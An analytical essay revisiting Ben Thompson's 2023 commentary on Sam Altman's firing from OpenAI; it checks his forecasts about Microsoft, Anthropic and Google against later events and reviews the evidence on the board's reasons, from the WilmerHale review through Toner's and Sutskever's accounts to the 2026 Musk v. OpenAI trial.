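Thompson argued in 2023 that OpenAI could not do without Microsoft, but by 2026 losing OpenAI would have hurt Microsoft too. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to the end of September. That was about 11% of the company's total, and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that found OpenAI accounted for an even larger share of its AI revenue.

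Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that period (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). OpenAI's own revenue in 2025 was only $13 billion, against spending of $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, citing the Financial Times). The figures are not directly comparable, because the periods overlap by only six months and OpenAI was growing fast, but a good part of what OpenAI paid Microsoft must have come from investors rather than customers. If investors become less willing to fund OpenAI, Microsoft could lose revenue while its stake also falls in value.

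The stake already makes Microsoft's profits harder to interpret. In the last quarter of 2025, the investment in OpenAI accounted for $7.6 billion of Microsoft's $38.5 billion net income, whereas a year earlier it had reduced net income by $0.9 billion. Most of the $7.6 billion seems to have been a paper gain from OpenAI's restructuring.

Microsoft has been preparing to rely less on OpenAI. It uses its own models in products such as Bing and PowerPoint, and in late 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to a report carried by invest24. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft's AI chief told staff the company had trained a model that beat OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power. An executive's boast to employees is weak evidence of the model's quality, though it is decent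 evidence that Microsoft wants to depend less on OpenAI. Microsoft was still benefiting from the old deal in April 2026, when it said on an earnings call that it was building on OpenAI's technology to lower its own costs.

### How Thompson's other forecasts turned out

Thompson expected "a good portion" of OpenAI's talent to flow to Microsoft, but the forecast failed within two days, and the staff stayed at OpenAI. Their threat to leave was still credible enough to move the board. The programmer Willison (2023), in *I'm on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, thought the threat damaged their image as "plucky independents" keeping AI out of corporate control.

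His doubts about Anthropic's future as an independent company proved less accurate. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic began trading as a separate company worth $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, beating the IPO record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

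Thompson was right that Anthropic could not pay for its computing power alone, but he missed that it could play several large companies off against one another. Amazon and Google had invested by the time he wrote, and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia followed. All three of the largest cloud companies came to sell its models. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, which had one big backer, Anthropic had several that were rivals, so none could dictate terms as Thompson thought Microsoft could.

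He was more cautious about OpenAI. He wrote that if any company could join the "Big Five" of American technology it was OpenAI, but that this now seemed "less likely", though "not impossible". OpenAI has since reached that scale in users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion users across the company's products in September 2026. OpenAI is also close in valuation. The share sale that the crisis put in doubt valued the company at $86 billion. By October 2026 it was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, with revenue nearing $70 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*.

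Unlike the largest technology companies, which paid for their growth mostly from their own earnings, OpenAI still needs outside funding. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of a reduced target of $20 billion, and puts its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Thompson and Sharp had returned to the comparison with large technology companies in October 2025, when Sharp Tech listed the differences between OpenAI and the seven largest among an episode's topics.

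Thompson said Google "might need to make some significant changes". Its new model, Gemini, was late, its cloud business was slowing, and he wondered how long its founders and shareholders would tolerate the perception that it was too slow. This described Google fairly in November 2023, but the forecast was vague, and it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong.

Google recovered. Its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, according to PPC Land, though OpenAI reports weekly users, a measure that gives a lower number for the same app. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft, which Thompson had placed with Altman "in the driver seat of AI", had no model in the top three. OpenAI is now a customer of Google's cloud business, which Thompson had thought was losing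 out because of AI.

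## What did the hosts not yet know about the board's reasons?

When the 21 November episode came out, the only official reason the board had given for firing Altman was his lack of candour. Outsiders did not know what he was supposed to have hidden.

Journalists had two main theories. The Atlantic described a power struggle between OpenAI's commercial and safety camps. Altman had called them "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drove them further apart. Bloomberg pointed to Altman's outside projects, especially his chip venture. Thompson wrote on Stratechery that Altman was exploring chips and hardware "apparently without the board's knowledge".

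Thompson mostly worked with the first theory. When he defended the board, he treated it as fact that the directors thought Altman's tribe was not building AI for humanity's benefit. Earlier in the same article, he had allowed that the cause might be "something else not yet reported".

The phrase "imperfect information" in the episode's title fits this shortage of facts. The title also mentions "the cult of Sam Altman", which probably refers to what Sharp Tech's description calls a "groundswell of support". Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Altman back, most presumably without knowing what the board had against him. The word "cult" suggests that at least one of the hosts found this support excessive, though it may only have been a joke.

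### Thompson's second thoughts

Near the end of his article, Thompson conceded that the firing "very well could have been for cause", meaning for misconduct rather than a disagreement about direction. He endorsed a column by the journalist Eric Newcomer, whose sources had told him that some directors believed Altman was dishonest and thought they could not oversee a company if they could not trust what its chief executive told them.

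Newcomer also listed older reasons for caution. Anthropic's founders had felt they had to leave OpenAI, Musk had turned against Altman, and nobody had fully explained Altman's departure from Y Combinator. Newcomer asked readers to "slow down and get more facts" before pressing the board to reverse its decision.

Thompson also distrusted his own judgement. He had publicly opposed AI doomers, so a story in which fearful directors wrecked a successful company fit his views, and he wrote that he was "wary of a narrative that confirms my priors". He had also just misjudged Microsoft's partnership. But he kept his main argument, in which he confidently described what the board believed. Newcomer's version was much closer to what the directors later said under oath.

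### Was it Q*?

By the 27 November episode there was a third theory, that the directors had acted out of fear of Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), OpenAI's mathematics project. Reuters had reported that several researchers wrote to the board about a powerful discovery they said could threaten humanity. The Information reported that some staff doubted OpenAI had the safeguards to commercialize such advanced models.

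The Sharp Tech hosts asked whether Q* was a major step toward AGI, which is a separate question from whether it got Altman fired. Evidence against Q* as the reason for the firing appeared the same day, when Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board never received a letter or any other formal communication about Q*. It added that the board had also not received a letter Musk had posted on X, which accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation".

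Platformer relied on unnamed sources close to OpenAI and its board, who might have had their own reasons to play down a safety scare, but later evidence supports its account. In 2026, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). A discovery in the autumn of 2023 cannot explain that, though it might have affected the timing of the vote. In press reports of the trial, Q* is not among the reasons that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave.

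### The law firm's review

Platformer described the promise of an independent review as one of the concessions the old directors won by holding out against Altman's team, which had first wanted all of them to resign. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which began the review in December 2023 and finished it in March 2024.

According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale found that Altman's removal resulted from a "breakdown in trust" between him and the old board. The firm also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and reasons. According to the summary, which 9to5Mac (2024) quotes, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners.

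According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but had not anticipated the instability that followed. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that WilmerHale also criticized the directors for acting without giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman got his seat back.

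This counted against the theory of two warring tribes. It also vindicated Altman less than his return to the board implied, because WilmerHale had found that the directors were telling the truth about why they fired him. The finding did not settle whether he had actually misled them. Outsiders could not check, because OpenAI published only a summary, and the lawyers reported to a board that had already accepted Altman's return.

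### What Toner said in public

Toner gave her fullest early account, which was not under oath, in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and "in some cases" been "outright lying to the board".

She gave four examples. The directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director without a financial interest in the company. He gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on several occasions. After she co-wrote a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Her examples did not include the chip venture, but she said there were others she could not share.

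The ChatGPT example sounds worse than it probably was, because hardly anyone expected the launch to matter much. The last example is much more serious because it concerns an attempt to change who oversaw Altman. Time magazine reported in December 2023 that Altman falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. A person familiar with Altman's view conceded at the time that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board.

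*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives more detail about two of the other complaints. It says Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. The Startup Fund held $175 million, and because Altman owned it, OpenAI's investors would not share its profits. Altman claimed that he did not benefit from the fund either.

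According to Toner, two executives went to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and said that Altman was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI. She said both had since tried to take this back. The directors told almost nobody what they were planning, because they expected Altman to fight them as soon as he found out.

Taylor replied that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited WilmerHale's findings and the support of more than 95% of employees, but did not dispute any of her examples. The start-up investor Paul Graham disputed her separate claim that Y Combinator had fired Altman. He said Altman had to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and chose OpenAI.

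### Sutskever's memo and the New Yorker

Sutskever gave a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025 in the lawsuit Musk had filed against OpenAI the year before. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asks about screenshots in a memo Sutskever had written for the directors. Marketing AI Institute reports that the memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Sutskever answered "Termination" when asked what he had thought the board should do about it.

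Sutskever had sent the memo only to the independent directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Many of the screenshots had come from Murati, whom the board then chose as Altman's interim replacement.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long New Yorker investigation of Altman's trustworthiness. They drew on Sutskever's material and on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

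Farrow and Marantz acknowledged that the documents contained no single decisive piece of evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes some of the smaller allegations, including that Altman offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream. Most bosses have probably done something similar. Other allegations concerned safety. As McCauley left a board meeting, an employee told her that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman had just briefed the board for hours without mentioning it.

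People on a call after the firing told the New Yorker that the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he did not recall this.

The New Yorker also questioned the WilmerHale review. According to thezvi's summary, the investigation focused on possible crimes, whereas OpenAI had said that WilmerHale examined management and governance. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Because that source was anonymous, readers have little basis for judging which account is true, but OpenAI could help by publishing WilmerHale's findings.

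### The testimony in court

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Altman's November 2023 ouster was only part of the case, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack his honesty, and for the first time a jury heard from most of the people involved.

In a sworn video deposition, Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the firing and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Local News Matters (2026) reports that she said Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. When OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the joint safety committee, he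 told the directors that it did not need one. Toner did say that the committee's procedures became "less slapdash" over time.

This need not contradict WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason, because a director can think a model is harmless and still object if the chief executive misreports whether anyone has checked it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made nearly the same point at the trial, saying that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that its version of the facts was true, so his testimony supports the principle but doesn't help establish what Altman did.

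McCauley, also in a video deposition, described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, recalled a proposal to buy power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. The two had disclosed their interest and did not vote, but she thought the deal was a "major bet on a speculative technology". Zilis worked for one of Musk's companies and had four children with him.

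Murati's recorded testimony is harder to reconcile with either side's account. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she complains of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She called him deceptive at times. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and in 2023 she pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, even though she had supplied much of Sutskever's evidence.

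Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed the accusations in his memo, which he had previously said was 52 pages long, and said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He also confirmed that after the firing, the remaining directors met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said he had not been excited about it.

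Altman testified the next day and denied being dishonest. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticized how the directors had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He acknowledged having heard people call him a liar.

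The witnesses against Altman were not fully independent of one another. Toner said the decision began when Sutskever approached her, and Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati's screenshots. Sutskever and Murati also both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI. Still, Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose a lot by damaging it, and he wrote the memo before he had a rival company to promote. The witnesses' accounts are fairly strong evidence that the directors' distrust was sincere, but weaker evidence for each accusation, since the public has not seen most of the underlying messages.

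The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board. On 18 May, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had run out. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they deliberated for about two hours and did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

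### Was the problem Altman or the structure?

In his April 2026 newsletter with Thompson, Sharp called the New Yorker investigation an "exhaustive recital" of questions people had asked about Altman for more than a decade, and compared it to a well-written Wikipedia entry with "a predetermined conclusion". He complained that it ignored "more dramatic questions than whether Sam Altman is a good person", but did not list them in the newsletter.

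Other readers disagreed about its value. John Gruber, who hosts another podcast with Thompson, praised its research and sourcing in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), the blogger manton sided more with Sharp and found "very little new". Sharp has a point that the questions are old. But OpenAI's directors needed to know whether they could rely on what Altman told them, not whether he was a good person, and that is as much a question of how to govern a company as of character.

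The evidence about honesty weakens part of Thompson's argument that OpenAI's corporate structure explains the firing. He presented the firing as something a board devoted to a mission would do and a board devoted to profit would not. But directors of an ordinary corporation might also fire a chief executive after reading 52 pages of evidence that he lied to colleagues. OpenAI's charter gave its directors another reason to care about Altman's conduct, though they could have objected to it without the charter.

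The mission was still part of the board's reasons, though. Sutskever connected Altman's behaviour to the safety of AGI, and the other directors were willing to discuss handing OpenAI to Anthropic. They would hardly have needed to consider a merger with a competitor if they had wanted only a more honest chief executive.

The structure also made honesty more important. McCauley testified that the nonprofit arrangement depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and Toner has said that Altman was the directors' main source of information about the company. The directors had the power to stop him but relied mainly on him to learn when they should. Having shareholders would not necessarily have solved this, because a share price reflects expected profits far more than whether somebody skipped a safety review. Directors with their own staff and direct access to the safety teams would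 have been less dependent on Altman, whatever OpenAI's legal form.

Thompson's argument about leverage still explains why the board failed to keep Altman out, which none of the evidence about its reasons for firing him does. Murati shared many of the directors' complaints about Altman, but she wanted him to stay because she was more worried about losing the company. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

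The directors made this worse by refusing to explain themselves, a mistake any kind of board could have made. They had a good reason for secrecy before the vote, because they feared Altman would stop them. But by Saturday 18 November he already knew about the vote, and employees were deciding whom to believe after hearing almost nothing from the board.
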